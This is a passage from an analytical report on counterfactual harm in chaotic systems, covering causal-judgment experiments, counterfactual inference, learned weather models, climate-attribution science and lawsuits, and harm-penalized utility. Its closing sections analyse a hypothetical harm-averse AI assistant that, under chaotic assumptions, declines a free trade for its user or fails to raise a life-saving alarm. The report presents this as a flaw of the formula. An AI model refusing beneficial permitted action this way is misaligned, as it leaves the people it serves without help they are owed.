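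Participants' ratings of how strongly studying caused passing fit a comparison that holds the exam topic fixed. Given the topic that came up, three days on that topic alone added 40 percentage points to the chance of passing, while three days on both topics added only 20. When participants judged responsibility, they gave more credit to the candidate who studied both topics and so hadn't relied on luck. Averaging over the topics would have produced a tie, because each kind of candidate gained 20 points on average. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from the agent's point of view at the time of acting, and causal strength from what they know about the actual circumstances.

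The samples were small, and participants might still have thought that someone who passed after studying both topics was more able. The experiments also concerned people trying to succeed at something rather than people who caused an injury by accident, so they are only indirect evidence about the window.

Grinfeld and colleagues also discuss an earlier study about imaginary lizard-like animals that got sore antennas after eating a certain plant. Participants were less willing to say that the plant had caused one animal's soreness if the plant's effect varied with the kind of water the animals drank, even when its average effect was the same. They didn't know which water this animal had drunk. When people do know the background, they seem to use it, as they did when they judged what caused a candidate to pass. If the same holds for the weather, people who saw a perfect simulation of the man's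 escape might call the window a strong cause of his injury and still think the woman was hardly responsible for it.

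## Can the counterfactual trajectory be known?

Nobody can simulate the man's escape perfectly. There may still be a fact about whether he would have escaped, just as there is a fact about how many leaves were on the tree that morning, though nobody counted them. Most of the research on chaos and counterfactuals concerns whether anyone could work out such a fact, rather than whether it exists.

When we use an ordinary structural causal model (SCM), we assume there is a fact about what would have happened, whereas Beckers's nondeterministic models can leave several outcomes open. Even in an ordinary SCM, we have to assume that every later disturbance would have been the same if the woman had left the window shut, and no measurement can check that. If we grant that assumption, we still have to infer the noise and run the equations.

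### Why hindsight helps with only one of the two trajectories

In the doubling example, suppose an observer records after each step only whether the pushed state is in the lower or upper half of its range. Each record gives one more binary digit of the pushed starting value. With 27 digits, the observer can locate the state at step 20 to within 0.008, so very crude measurements are enough to reconstruct what happened.

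She can't tell from her records what would have happened without the push. The unpushed state at step 20 differs from the pushed one by 2²⁰·E, and her records depend only on the sum X(0) + E. Because X(0) is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the sum carries no information about E. However long she records, the unpushed state could still be anywhere, and the probability of a misfortune without the push stays at 1%. To do better, she would have to measure the push itself to within about a hundredth of its maximum size, which is a hundred-millionth of the whole range.

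A good reconstruction of the actual trajectory is therefore no evidence of a good estimate of the counterfactual one.

### Estimating counterfactuals in the Lorenz system

Aalaila and colleagues found the same gap in a more realistic setting, where the person estimating the counterfactual knows the form of the equations but has only noisy measurements. They simulated two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system and the Rössler system (a simpler set of three equations). As a non-chaotic comparison, they also simulated logistic growth, which describes a population that approaches a fixed ceiling.

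The counterfactual question was what would have happened from a different starting point. In the chaotic systems, the first variable started 0.0001 higher. In the logistic system, the population started at 20 instead of 10.

To infer the noise, they used a *nested particle filter*, which keeps 200 guesses at the equations' parameters and, for each of these, 200 guesses at the hidden state:

1. Change each parameter guess slightly at random.
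2. Move each state guess forward one step with the equations, and add random noise.
3. Give each state guess a weight according to how well it matches the new measurement.
4. Give each parameter guess the average weight of its state guesses, then drop the poor ones and copy the good ones.

After the last measurement, a backward pass revises the weights in the light of everything that came later. The noise at each step is then the estimated state minus the state the equations predicted from the step before. Aalaila and colleagues drew noise from the resulting distribution and ran the equations from the altered start, under three assumptions about the parameters. In the Lorenz system, the runs visibly left the reference trajectory at these points:

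| Parameters used in the counterfactual run | Step at which it diverges | The same in the model's time units |
|---|---|---|
| True values | About 500 | 25 |
| Best single estimate | About 300 | 15 |
| Random draws from the range of plausible values | About 10 | 0.5 |

The Rössler system behaved similarly. In both systems, the filter had recovered the actual trajectory well, so the error in the counterfactual could not be detected from the fit to the data. In the logistic system, the counterfactual runs stayed near the reference despite the much larger change, because the population approaches the same ceiling from either starting point. Uncertain parameters spread the runs out, but only within limits.

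#### A reference without noise

The 500 steps don't measure how long a counterfactual stays reliable, because Aalaila and colleagues computed their reference trajectory without noise, whereas Pearl's procedure keeps the noise from the actual trajectory. With the true parameters, the estimated run and the reference follow the same equations from the same altered start, so only the noise can make them diverge. Even a run with perfectly estimated noise would have diverged from this reference. Since Aalaila and colleagues simulated the original data, they could have replayed its actual noise from the altered start and compared their estimates with the result.

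This objection applies less to the comparison between the rows of the table, because all three kinds of run are measured against the same reference. Replacing the true parameters with good estimates made the divergence occur about 200 steps earlier. This supports the paper's main claim that a model can be accurate enough to track what happened but too inaccurate to predict what would have happened.

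#### When every variable is visible

Better measurements solve only part of the problem. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, look for the source of a fault by asking whether it would still have occurred if one part of the system had behaved normally at one moment. They observe every variable and assume that the noise is simply added at each step:

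noise = observed change − change predicted by the equations

The noise then has one exact value at each step, and feeding it back into the model reproduces the observed path perfectly.

With the inferred noise added back, the model reproduces the observed trajectory even if its equations are wrong, because subtracting its predictions from the observations counts any error in the equations as noise. This noise corrects the error only at the states the system actually passed through. On the counterfactual path the equations are wrong by a different amount, so the correction no longer fully cancels the error. The remaining error is tiny while the two paths are close together, but in a chaotic system the paths separate and the error grows.

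### When the observed path stops being informative

Many decision models use discrete states instead of continuous quantities. A *Markov decision process* specifies the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) ask how far an observed path, such as the course of a patient's illness, remains informative about the path she would have followed under different treatment.

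The probabilities alone don't determine the answer, so Kazemi and colleagues adopt an existing construction, the *Gumbel-max* model. At each step, every possible next state s gets a score:

log P(s | current state, action) + G_s

Here G_s is a random number drawn separately for each state from the standard Gumbel distribution. The system moves to the state with the highest score, which reproduces the correct probabilities. The observed move limits what the random numbers could have been. To compute a counterfactual, we draw many sets of them, discard those that would not have produced that move, and recalculate the scores with the new action.

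An observed move gives no information about the random numbers attached to states it could not have led to. Kazemi and colleagues prove that if a counterfactual step can lead only to such states, its counterfactual probabilities equal its interventional ones. They therefore say that the observed path *influences* a counterfactual step if the observed and counterfactual steps have at least one possible next state in common. Suppose a patient is in intensive care, but with earlier treatment would have been at home. If no next state is possible from both, her actual decline gives no information about how she would have fared at home, and the counterfactual prediction for her is the same as the forecast for anyone in that position.

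#### The cost of staying close to the evidence

Kazemi and colleagues want each explanation to stay about the individual, so they search for the best alternative sequence of actions among those the observed path influences. Requiring influence at every step leaves few alternatives. Their looser version requires that an overlap with the observed path be reachable within k steps, so a larger k permits paths further from it.

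They tried this on three simulated problems:

- In a four-by-four grid, an agent had fallen into a dangerous square at the third step. For k up to 6, every permitted alternative also led there. From k = 7, the agent could reach the goal.
- In an epidemic that began with one infected person and nine susceptible ones, the observed policy was to do nothing. Results improved steadily as the constraint loosened. Without it, the best policy vaccinated the infected person at the first step and ended the epidemic.
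- In a model of sepsis, a patient whose course was merely poor could get the best available result with k = 3. A patient whose course was catastrophic needed a much looser constraint, because avoiding death meant changing the first few treatments, which led far from what had happened.

The constraint is therefore most limiting after a disaster, which is when people are most likely to ask about harm. It is a sensible way to choose explanations, but it can't show that the excluded paths would not have occurred. If earlier treatment would probably have kept a patient out of intensive care, its absence may well have harmed her, even if we can infer little from her actual decline about how she would have fared at home.

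A counterfactual can pass the overlap test and still be wrong. Suppose we model the push in the doubling example with just two states, misfortune and no misfortune. Both are possible with or without the push, so the test finds influence. Their probabilities are also the same under both actions, so the scores are the same, and the Gumbel-max model implies that every victim would have suffered misfortune without the push. The push's expected harm is therefore zero under this model, but 0.0099 under the doubling dynamics.

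The error comes from *counterfactual stability*, a property that Kazemi and colleagues consider desirable. Under this property, the outcome stays as observed unless the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. With two outcomes, an action that raises the chance of survival can then never kill anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 also gets an expected harm of zero, although it kills a tenth of patients who would have recovered without it. For yes-or-no outcomes, this construction always gives the lowest harm consistent with the trial data. Its result for the push depends on an incorrect counterfactual for the man.

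### Learned weather models and small disturbances

To replay eight weeks of weather with the window shut, we would need a model of the atmosphere. Machine-learned models are an obvious candidate because they can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). These models forecast well, but a counterfactual also depends on how a model responds to a tiny change in its starting state.

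Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested this with Pangu-Weather. According to physics-based models, tiny disturbances in the real atmosphere grow much faster at first than large ones. In Pangu-Weather, disturbances of every size grew at the same slow rate, which wrongly implies that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

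*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test with six learned models. Each model ran from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in present-day measurements, and the paper compared the results with those of ICON, a conventional physics-based model. In ICON's most detailed version, the variance of the winds across the five runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. Separate 45-day runs with initial differences of various sizes showed whether each model implied a limit to prediction.

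| Model | Early growth of a tiny disturbance | Implied limit to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast, starting in areas of heavy rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora; also FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Slow | None |
| GraphCast | Fast, from numerical noise | 15 days on graphics processors, 17 on ordinary ones |
| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
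| FourCastNet and GenCast on graphics processors | Slightly fast, from numerical noise | Unclear |

After about two days, the differences grew at a similar rate in all the models, doubling roughly once a day. The learned models are therefore chaotic, but they lack the initial rapid growth at small scales.

Chen and colleagues examined four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, differences between runs spread to larger scales over time, as expected. At a scale of about 400 km, the spread in NeuralGCM's ensemble version started at less than a tenth of the expected size and remained too small. The other three models had about the full spread at that scale from the first forecast step, so this comparison is a weak test of whether they could have produced it through gradual growth. The runs also used different internal random numbers, which a counterfactual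 must hold fixed.

#### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig trace the problem to the training data. The models learn from records of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. A model trained on such records to minimise its average error learns to give nearly the same forecast for nearly the same input.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for leaving out small, fast motions, where errors grow quickest. To test this, they trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, lacked the fast growth, while those trained on the full data came close to reproducing it. The data contained no measurement error, so the omission alone was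 enough to remove the fast growth.

Restoring the growth made the forecasts worse. The networks with complete data had errors about seven times as large for the slow variables. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at a time forecast usefully for 9.3 days and showed no fast growth. The version that advances it 1 hour at a time showed fast growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this growth is physically right, and at the smallest scales it exceeded what the real data could support. A developer who selects models for accurate forecasts may therefore reject those with the growth needed for counterfactuals.

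#### What this does to the harm figures

A model that damps small differences keeps the two versions of the weather similar for too long, and so understates counterfactual harm. Suppose a learned version of the doubling example gives the correct 1% risk, but the gap between the pushed and unpushed states doubles only every second step. After twenty steps, the gap is as large as it should have been after ten. A person who suffers the misfortune then counts as harmed to degree 0.05 instead of 0.99. The benefits shrink by the same amount, so checking forecasts or average outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

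In weather, the understatement is largest at intermediate times. If differences double once a day, a disturbance of one part in a billion takes a month to reach full size, and after twenty days it is about a thousandth of that. In a physics-based model, it would already have reached full size by then. Eight weeks allows 56 doublings, enough for almost any disturbance the computer can represent to reach full size.

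The puff from the window probably isn't one of them. Ten cubic metres of air moving at one metre per second would change the average wind in a model cell 28 km across and 100 m deep by about a ten-billionth of a metre per second. Learned models typically store numbers to about seven significant digits, so a wind of 10 metres per second would round to the same number with or without the puff. The two runs would therefore start out identical. On a perfectly repeatable computer they would stay identical however far ahead they ran, and comparing them would show no harm.

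Selz and Craig note that two runs from identical starting states can produce different results on graphics processors. Someone comparing a run with the window open and a run with it shut might therefore mistake the effect of rounding errors for the effect of the window. Running the same case twice would expose this, and any attempt at a weather counterfactual should include that check.

### What perfect knowledge would change

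Suppose a hundred people have suffered the misfortune twenty steps after a push. Without knowing the noise, we say each was harmed to degree 0.99, for a total of 99. If we could remove all these obstacles and learn the exact values of X(0) and E in every case, we would find that about ninety-nine people would have escaped, with a harm of 1 each, and about one would have suffered anyway, with a harm of 0, so the total would still be about 99.

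So a defendant isn't exempt from the definition just because nobody can compute the counterfactual trajectory. After thorough mixing, applying the definition requires only the ordinary probability of staying safe, which is easy to estimate. Not knowing the trajectory only prevents us from identifying the one person in a hundred whom the push made no worse off.

More accurate estimates wouldn't show that the definition is right either. If Aalaila and colleagues had recovered every trajectory perfectly, or a learned model had reproduced the atmosphere's error growth exactly, we would know more about who would have escaped, but not whether the fact that someone would have escaped is enough to make the push or the open window a harm.

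## How climate science attributes harm in a chaotic system

People have been adding greenhouse gases to the air for well over a century, and a small disturbance can rearrange the weather within weeks. If nobody had emitted these gases, almost no recent storm would have struck when and where it did, and other storms would have struck instead. By the but-for test, emissions therefore caused nearly every recent weather disaster, but so did opening almost any window in 1900. Unlike opening a window, emitting greenhouse gases also makes some kinds of weather more likely. Climate scientists have developed ways to measure this effect, and people who have suffered losses want courts to act on the results.

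### Two sets of simulations

Researchers define the event, usually as a number that crosses a threshold, such as a European summer at least 1.6°C warmer than average. They then run a climate model many times with the greenhouse gases people have emitted. Each run starts from a slightly different state, and chaos turns these differences into unrelated sequences of weather. The share of runs in which the event occurs is an estimate of its probability, p1, so no run has to reproduce the weather that actually happened. A second set of runs without those emissions gives the corresponding probability, p0.

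Climate scientists usually summarize the change in risk with the *fraction of attributable risk*, 1 − p0/p1, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. If emissions raise the probability of an event from p0 = 1% to p1 = 4%, the fraction is 0.75. They have often concluded from this measure only that emissions made a kind of event more likely, not that emissions caused a particular event.

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, argue that this is often too cautious. They propose estimating the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an event that occurred would not have occurred without the emissions. It equals 1 − p0/p1 under two conditions:

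- *Exogeneity*: nothing influences both the emissions and the event. This holds automatically in the simulations, because the researchers set the emissions themselves.
- *Monotonicity*: emissions never prevent an event that would have happened without them.

Hannart and colleagues apply the probability of necessity to the European heatwave of 2003. Based on earlier simulations, they estimate that a summer that hot would occur once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9, so they conclude that emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave. These figures are uncertain because limited computing power usually restricts researchers to between 10 and 100 runs, who then estimate the frequency of rarer events by fitting a curve. Hannart and colleagues chose 1,250 years from a range of 350 to 2,500.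 With 350 years, the probability of necessity would be about 0.64.

They also calculate the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding emissions would have produced the event in a case where both the emissions and the event were absent. For the 2003 heatwave it is 0.007. They think courts should care about necessity, and illustrate this with a man who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits somebody a kilometre away. A slight gust would have saved the victim, so the shot was far from sufficient for the injury, but it was necessary because the victim would have been unhurt without it.

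The woman who opened the window is in almost the same position as the gunman, except that a person in a deserted place has almost no chance of being shot unless somebody fires, while the man in Galway faced the same risk with the window shut. The formula 1 − p0/p1 therefore gives nearly 1 for the gunman and 0 for the woman. The result of 0 for her depends on the assumption that opening a window never prevents an accident.

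### Do emissions never prevent a heatwave?

Without monotonicity, the two probabilities give only a range for the probability of necessity (PN):

max{0, 1 − p0/p1} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − p0)/p1}

Hannart and colleagues give the lower limit on PN. Dividing the earlier bounds on expected harm by p1 gives both limits. If the weather in the two worlds is independent, PN is 1 − p0.

The following comparison of the two assumptions is original to this report:

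| Cause and event | p0 | p1 | PN if the cause never prevents the event | PN if the two worlds are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, an event four times as likely | 1% | 4% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Emissions, the 2003 heatwave | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Emissions, at least one such heatwave in 200 years | 15% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| An open window, an accident with a 1% risk | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |

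To see how the columns differ, suppose the event in the first row happens in 400 of 10,000 summers with emissions and in 100 of them without. If emissions never prevent the event, those 100 summers are among the 400, and emissions cause the event in the other 300. If the two worlds are independent, only about 4 summers have the event in both, so emissions cause about 396 events and prevent about 96, which is also a net increase of 300.

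Hannart and colleagues defend monotonicity by arguing that, for many kinds of event, it isn't physically realistic for emissions to prevent one if all other conditions stay the same. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a condition. If the summer's weather pattern stays the same and the air is simply warmer, then a heatwave that would have crossed the threshold without emissions also crosses it with them. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so if we could remove the emissions and rerun history from 1850, the summer of 2003 would have a different weather pattern, and some other summer that was actually mild would be very hot. Treating heatwaves in the two worlds as independent is therefore closer to what would have happened, though not exact, because the worlds would share influences such as volcanic eruptions, which can cool both in the same year.

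Independence is the more accurate assumption, but it is less useful in court than monotonicity. A civil court normally asks whether it is more likely than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's act. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity reaches one half only if the cause at least doubles the risk, a threshold that *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) also gives. Under independence, it exceeds one half for every event with a p0 below one half, even if the cause didn't change the risk, so a court that accepted independence would have to hold the woman responsible for the branch.

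The third row shows that the choice matters less for broader events. Hannart and colleagues ask whether emissions caused at least one heatwave like that of 2003 during the 200 years of the industrial period. They assume that the yearly probabilities stayed constant, which they call an unrealistic simplification. Scrambling the weather changes which years are hot much more than it changes whether any year is hot, so the two assumptions give similar values, 0.81 and 0.85. The probability of sufficiency also rises, to about 0.8.

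### Keeping the weather pattern fixed

In the *storyline* approach, researchers take the weather pattern as given, such as an area of high pressure that sat over a region for a week, and ask how much worse warming made its effects, rather than how likely the event was. This relies on well-understood physics, such as warmer air being able to hold more moisture. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, describe it as a deterministic account of causation instead of a probabilistic one. They also mention a study with similar logic, in which Strauss and colleagues used a flood model to estimate how much of Hurricane Sandy's damage in New York came from human-caused sea-level rise.

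Under this approach, the woman's window does no harm because it has no effect on the storm once we hold the weather pattern fixed. This differs from averaging over fine detail while holding stable facts fixed, because the weather pattern is itself an effect of earlier emissions and earlier windows. Holding it fixed leaves out their effects through the weather pattern, just as path-specific harm leaves out effects through certain causal paths.

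The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same event. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and warming shifts it up by half a degree. For a summer 3°C above the old average, a storyline study would attribute half a degree to warming, or a sixth of the excess. A probabilistic study would find summers at least that hot 4.6 times as likely as before, with an attributable fraction of 0.78. Both results are correct, but if damage increases steadily with temperature, the first is more relevant to how much of it warming caused. If damage occurs only above that 3°C threshold, a storyline study would attribute all of it to warming in any summer that passed the threshold by less than half a degree.

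Advocates of storylines, such as climate scientists Kevin Trenberth and Theodore Shepherd, argue that climate models simulate temperature and moisture much better than they simulate weather patterns. A probabilistic study may therefore find no clear effect only because its estimates of p0 and p1 are too rough, even when warming plainly made a flood deeper. Defenders of the probabilistic approach, including Friederike Otto, one of Hannart's co-authors, object that a storyline leaves out any effect of warming on the weather pattern itself. Suppose warming doubles the chance that a certain kind of storm causes a flood, from 20% to 40%, but halves the yearly chance of such a storm, from 10% to 5%. The yearly flood risk is 2% in both climates, but a storyline study of any one flood would still find that warming had made it worse.

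Which approach is better depends on the question. Someone deciding where to build needs to know the total change in risk. For someone whose house has already flooded, a storyline gives a more specific answer, but it estimates how much worse climate change made the storm, not whether the house would have flooded without climate change. Neither approach answers that second question, the but-for question, for a chaotic atmosphere.

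Under either approach, scientists are more confident about some kinds of weather than others. A July 2026 review by the US National Academies found that researchers can link heatwaves and heavy rain to climate change with high confidence, but thunderstorms and tornadoes with much less, according to AFP's *New science report could boost climate suits against oil giants* (2026). The review also found that storyline studies are becoming more accurate, according to Truthout's *Republicans Are Trying to Give Big Oil Immunity for Causing Climate Chaos*.

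### From all emissions to one company's

Two studies published in *Nature* in 2025 extended attribution to individual fossil-fuel producers. Both count the emissions from burning the fuel a company sold as well as those from producing it.

#### Heatwaves and probabilities

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves that a disaster database recorded between 2000 and 2023, and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. They worked in three steps:

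1. For each heatwave, they fitted a probability curve to the region's temperatures, using weather records and climate models. The curve shifts in proportion to global average temperature, so it gives the heatwave's probability in today's climate and in that of 1850–1900.
2. They ran a simpler climate model with and without each producer's emissions to find out how much that producer had warmed the planet. Together, the 180 producers account for 0.67°C of the 1.3°C of warming by 2023.
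3. They used the curve to convert each producer's share of the warming into a change in the heatwave's probability.

The third step is difficult because a producer's effect on the probability depends on how much everyone else has emitted. They therefore calculated the effect twice, once by removing the producer's emissions from the present climate and once by adding them to a climate without the other contributors' emissions, and averaged the results.

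Climate change made all the heatwaves more likely. The median increase was about 20-fold for those in 2000–2009 and 200-fold for those in 2010–2019. For 55 heatwaves it was at least 10,000-fold, which Quilcaille and colleagues describe as virtually impossible without climate change. They report that emissions from the largest producer, the former Soviet Union, were enough on their own to make 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely. Emissions from the smallest, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, were enough to do this for 16.

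These last figures are easy to misread because they compare the producer's contribution with a pre-industrial probability close to zero. Suppose a heatwave's yearly probability was one in 100 million before industry and is 1% now, and removing one company's emissions would lower it to 0.98%. Adding those emissions alone to the pre-industrial climate would change almost nothing, so the average of the two effects is about 0.01 percentage points. That is 10,000 times the pre-industrial probability, but the company accounts for only 2% of the present risk. The multiplier comes almost entirely from the effect calculated with everyone else's emissions present, so it doesn't show that the company's emissions alone could have produced the heatwave.

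The two readings of necessity also give very different probabilities for the company in this example. If its emissions never prevent a heatwave, the probability that this heatwave would not have happened without them is 2%. If the weather with the company is independent of the weather without it, the probability is 99%. A single company's emissions change the risk so little that their effect on any one heatwave is almost like that of opening a window.

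Quilcaille and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves they began with were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, because the database covers those regions poorly. They also leave out the cooling effect of particles released by burning fuel, which would reduce the fossil-fuel sector's contribution by about 10%. Their estimates for single events are rough. For the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, their central estimate is that climate change raised the probability more than 10,000-fold, but the lower end of the range is sevenfold.

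#### Losses in dollars

Callahan and Mankin estimated how much money people lost to extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They removed one company's emissions at a time from a simple climate model, then used 80 simulations from larger models to convert the resulting change in global temperature into a change in each region's five hottest days of the year. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between those days and economic growth.

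"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimates that the world would have been $28 trillion richer without the extreme heat caused by emissions from 111 producers, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share of the loss is about $2 trillion. The tropics bear the heaviest losses. The ranges are proportionally wider for individual heatwaves. Chevron's emissions cost France an estimated $3 billion in the 2003 heatwave, with a range of $0.05 billion to $7 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the range includes a small gain.

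Callahan and Mankin present these comparisons as tests of but-for causation. They subtracted the modelled effect of Chevron's emissions from recorded temperatures rather than rerunning the weather without the company, so the hot and cool years come in the same order in both versions. In their counterfactual, France still has a heatwave in 2003, and the five largest producers together account for only 0.11°C of it. In an exact counterfactual, the heatwave would almost certainly not have happened that year, and the but-for test would attribute its entire cost to Chevron, and the same cost again to every other emitter.

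The method is close to a storyline for a single heatwave, but closer to a comparison of average outcomes over thirty years and the whole world, because changing which years are hot affects the total much less than it affects any one year. Ignoring chaos therefore matters less for the cumulative figures than for the figures for single events.

Critics can also question the default. Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions and leave the rest of the economy as it was. If Chevron had never sold its oil, other companies might have sold more of theirs, just as the rebels would have killed the refugees if the drone hadn't. Callahan and Mankin say the calculation could equally represent a company that sold the same fuel but captured the emissions. The estimate also depends on the date from which we count emissions. A producer responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion of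 losses if we count from 1850, but $2.5 trillion if we count from 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change.

Their totals also leave out the benefits of the energy. They acknowledge that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity, but compare the companies to a drug maker that fails to warn patients about side effects and is still liable even if the drug works.

Callahan has since extended the work to the probabilities of extreme heat and rain. Mother Jones' *It just got way easier to sue fossil fuel companies over climate change* (2026) reports that he used more than 150 simulations from eight climate models to estimate how much a single company or country had raised the risk. He found no level of emissions too small to contribute to that risk.

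### Use in court

Vermont's legislature received a draft of Callahan and Mankin's research in February 2024, and the state later passed a law requiring fossil-fuel companies to pay for climate damage. But as of May 2025, no climate lawsuit anywhere had led to an award of damages for liability, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

In the United States, nearly 40 cases against oil companies were pending in July 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026). At least five had reached discovery, the last major stage before a trial. In one newer case over a single death, Misti Leon sued Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and others after her mother died of overheating in Washington state during the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, which lets the claim proceed but doesn't decide whether the evidence of causation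 is good enough.

The claims may fail for reasons unrelated to causation. The US Supreme Court was due to consider a case from Boulder, Colorado, in the autumn of 2026, and its decision could affect many of the other cases. Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana have recently passed laws that protect fossil-fuel companies from lawsuits over greenhouse gases.

If a case like Leon's reaches a jury, the plaintiff will have to connect one death to particular companies. Connecting it to emissions as a whole is fairly easy, since scientists have called the heatwave virtually impossible without climate change. For a single company, the usual formula would probably give a figure far below one half, because removing one producer changes the risk very little. The exact counterfactual would give a figure far above one half, but it would do the same for anyone who had opened a window early enough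 for the disturbance to grow and change the weather.

Callahan and Mankin describe a 2003 proposal by the physicist Myles Allen for assigning liability without the but-for test. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it is responsible for two thirds of the risk, and those who caused the warming would owe two thirds of the damage, divided according to their contributions. A company that caused 3% of the warming would pay 2% of the cost. This works however many emitters there are, and someone who changed the weather without adding to the warming would owe nothing. But some US jurisdictions limit this kind of shared liability, and Callahan and Mankin warn that courts may be reluctant to accept it in place of the but-for test.

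## What a harm-averse decision-maker would do

A court looks for harm after the event, but a doctor or an automated assistant has to weigh it before acting. For such agents, Richens and colleagues propose the *harm-penalized utility*:

V = U − w·h

U is the utility of the person affected, h is the counterfactual harm measured against the default action, and w, the *harm aversion*, sets how much extra weight the agent gives to harm. Benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, so an action beats the default only if

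E[b] > (1 + w)·E[h]

With w = 0 the agent maximizes expected utility. With w = 1 it needs more than two units of benefit for each unit of harm.

For any positive w, an agent that maximizes V never takes a strictly harmful action, because the less harmful alternative would have a higher V.

Avoiding harm can also mean giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues apply the penalty to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a model, fitted to trial data, that predicts how much each dose reduces symptoms. The default is no dose. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without the penalty and 17.3 mg with w = 100. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effect bring large increases in harm, so a lower dose can avoid 90% of the harm while giving up 2% of the effect.

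### An assistant and a stock market

Richens and colleagues also defend the penalty with an example about money. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged.

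An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so she loses $2,000 when she would otherwise have lost $100. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variance, never makes the clever trade. It prefers to shrink the investment or cancel it, because it doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return. It either multiplies the investment or makes the trade, depending on w.

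This example assumes that the market does the same thing whatever the assistant does. Suppose instead that the market is chaotic, so that any order the assistant places leads to an unrelated return with the same mean and spread. These figures, like the other calculations below, are original to this report:

| Action | Change in expected return | Expected harm, same market | Expected harm, unrelated market |
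|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | +$1,900 | $158 | $184 |
| Clever trade | +$10 | $0 | $52 |
| Cancel | −$20 | $51 | $51 |

In the first market, the assistant multiplies the investment if w is below about 12 and makes the trade if w is higher. In the second, the trade does as much harm as cancelling, and an assistant with w above about 10 does nothing, turning down a free $10 even though the trade improves Alice's chance of reaching any given return. Here the harm-averse assistant has the same fault that Richens and colleagues find in the risk-averse one, because it attributes the market's ordinary fluctuations to its own actions.

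### A million strangers

The penalty grows with the number of people an act eventually affects. Suppose that a million distant people each have a 0.001 risk of dying, and that every action other than the default leaves this risk unchanged but makes their outcomes independent of those under the default. The chance that a given person dies under such an action but would have lived under the default is 0.001 × 0.999, so the action carries 999 expected harms and 999 expected benefits. These cancel in the expected utility, but the penalty of 999w remains. An action that also saves people nearby must save more than 999w of them to beat the default of doing nothing, so an agent with w = 10 would not raise an alarm that would save 9,000 people from drowning.

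We could instead calculate harm from the total number of distant survivors. If the deaths are separate accidents, the death toll under each action has a standard deviation of about 32, and the difference between two independent tolls has a standard deviation of about 44.7. If we count the shortfall as zero whenever the action does better, the average shortfall is 44.7/√(2π), or about 18 lives. If the people saved nearby count towards the same total, they offset part of any shortfall and lower the threshold further.

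| Harm aversion w | Lives to save if harm is counted person by person | If counted on the distant total | If counted on one total for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 178 | 42 |
| 100 | 99,900 | 1,783 | 77 |

This reduction in expected harm depends on the accidents being independent. If the million people live in towns of 1,000 and each storm kills a whole town, the expected harm on the distant total is about 520. If a single storm kills everybody or nobody, the expected harm is 999 again.

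### Why doing nothing is free

The default escapes the penalty because the formula compares it with itself, and it would do so however much it disturbed the atmosphere.

The penalty need not change how the agent ranks the other actions. If two of them leave the distant risk at 0.001, each carries the same penalty of 999w, which cancels when the agent compares them. If taking any amount of aripiprazole reshuffled which people later had accidents, the best positive dose would stay the same, but the agent might now prefer to give no drug.

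The agent's later choices depend on how the designer sets the default. If the default is to sit still for a whole day, the first departure makes distant outcomes independent of what they would have been under the default, and later departures can't make them any more so. The agent therefore does nothing until an action is worth 999w, and after that it can act without further penalty. If the designer resets the comparison before each action, the penalty applies every time.

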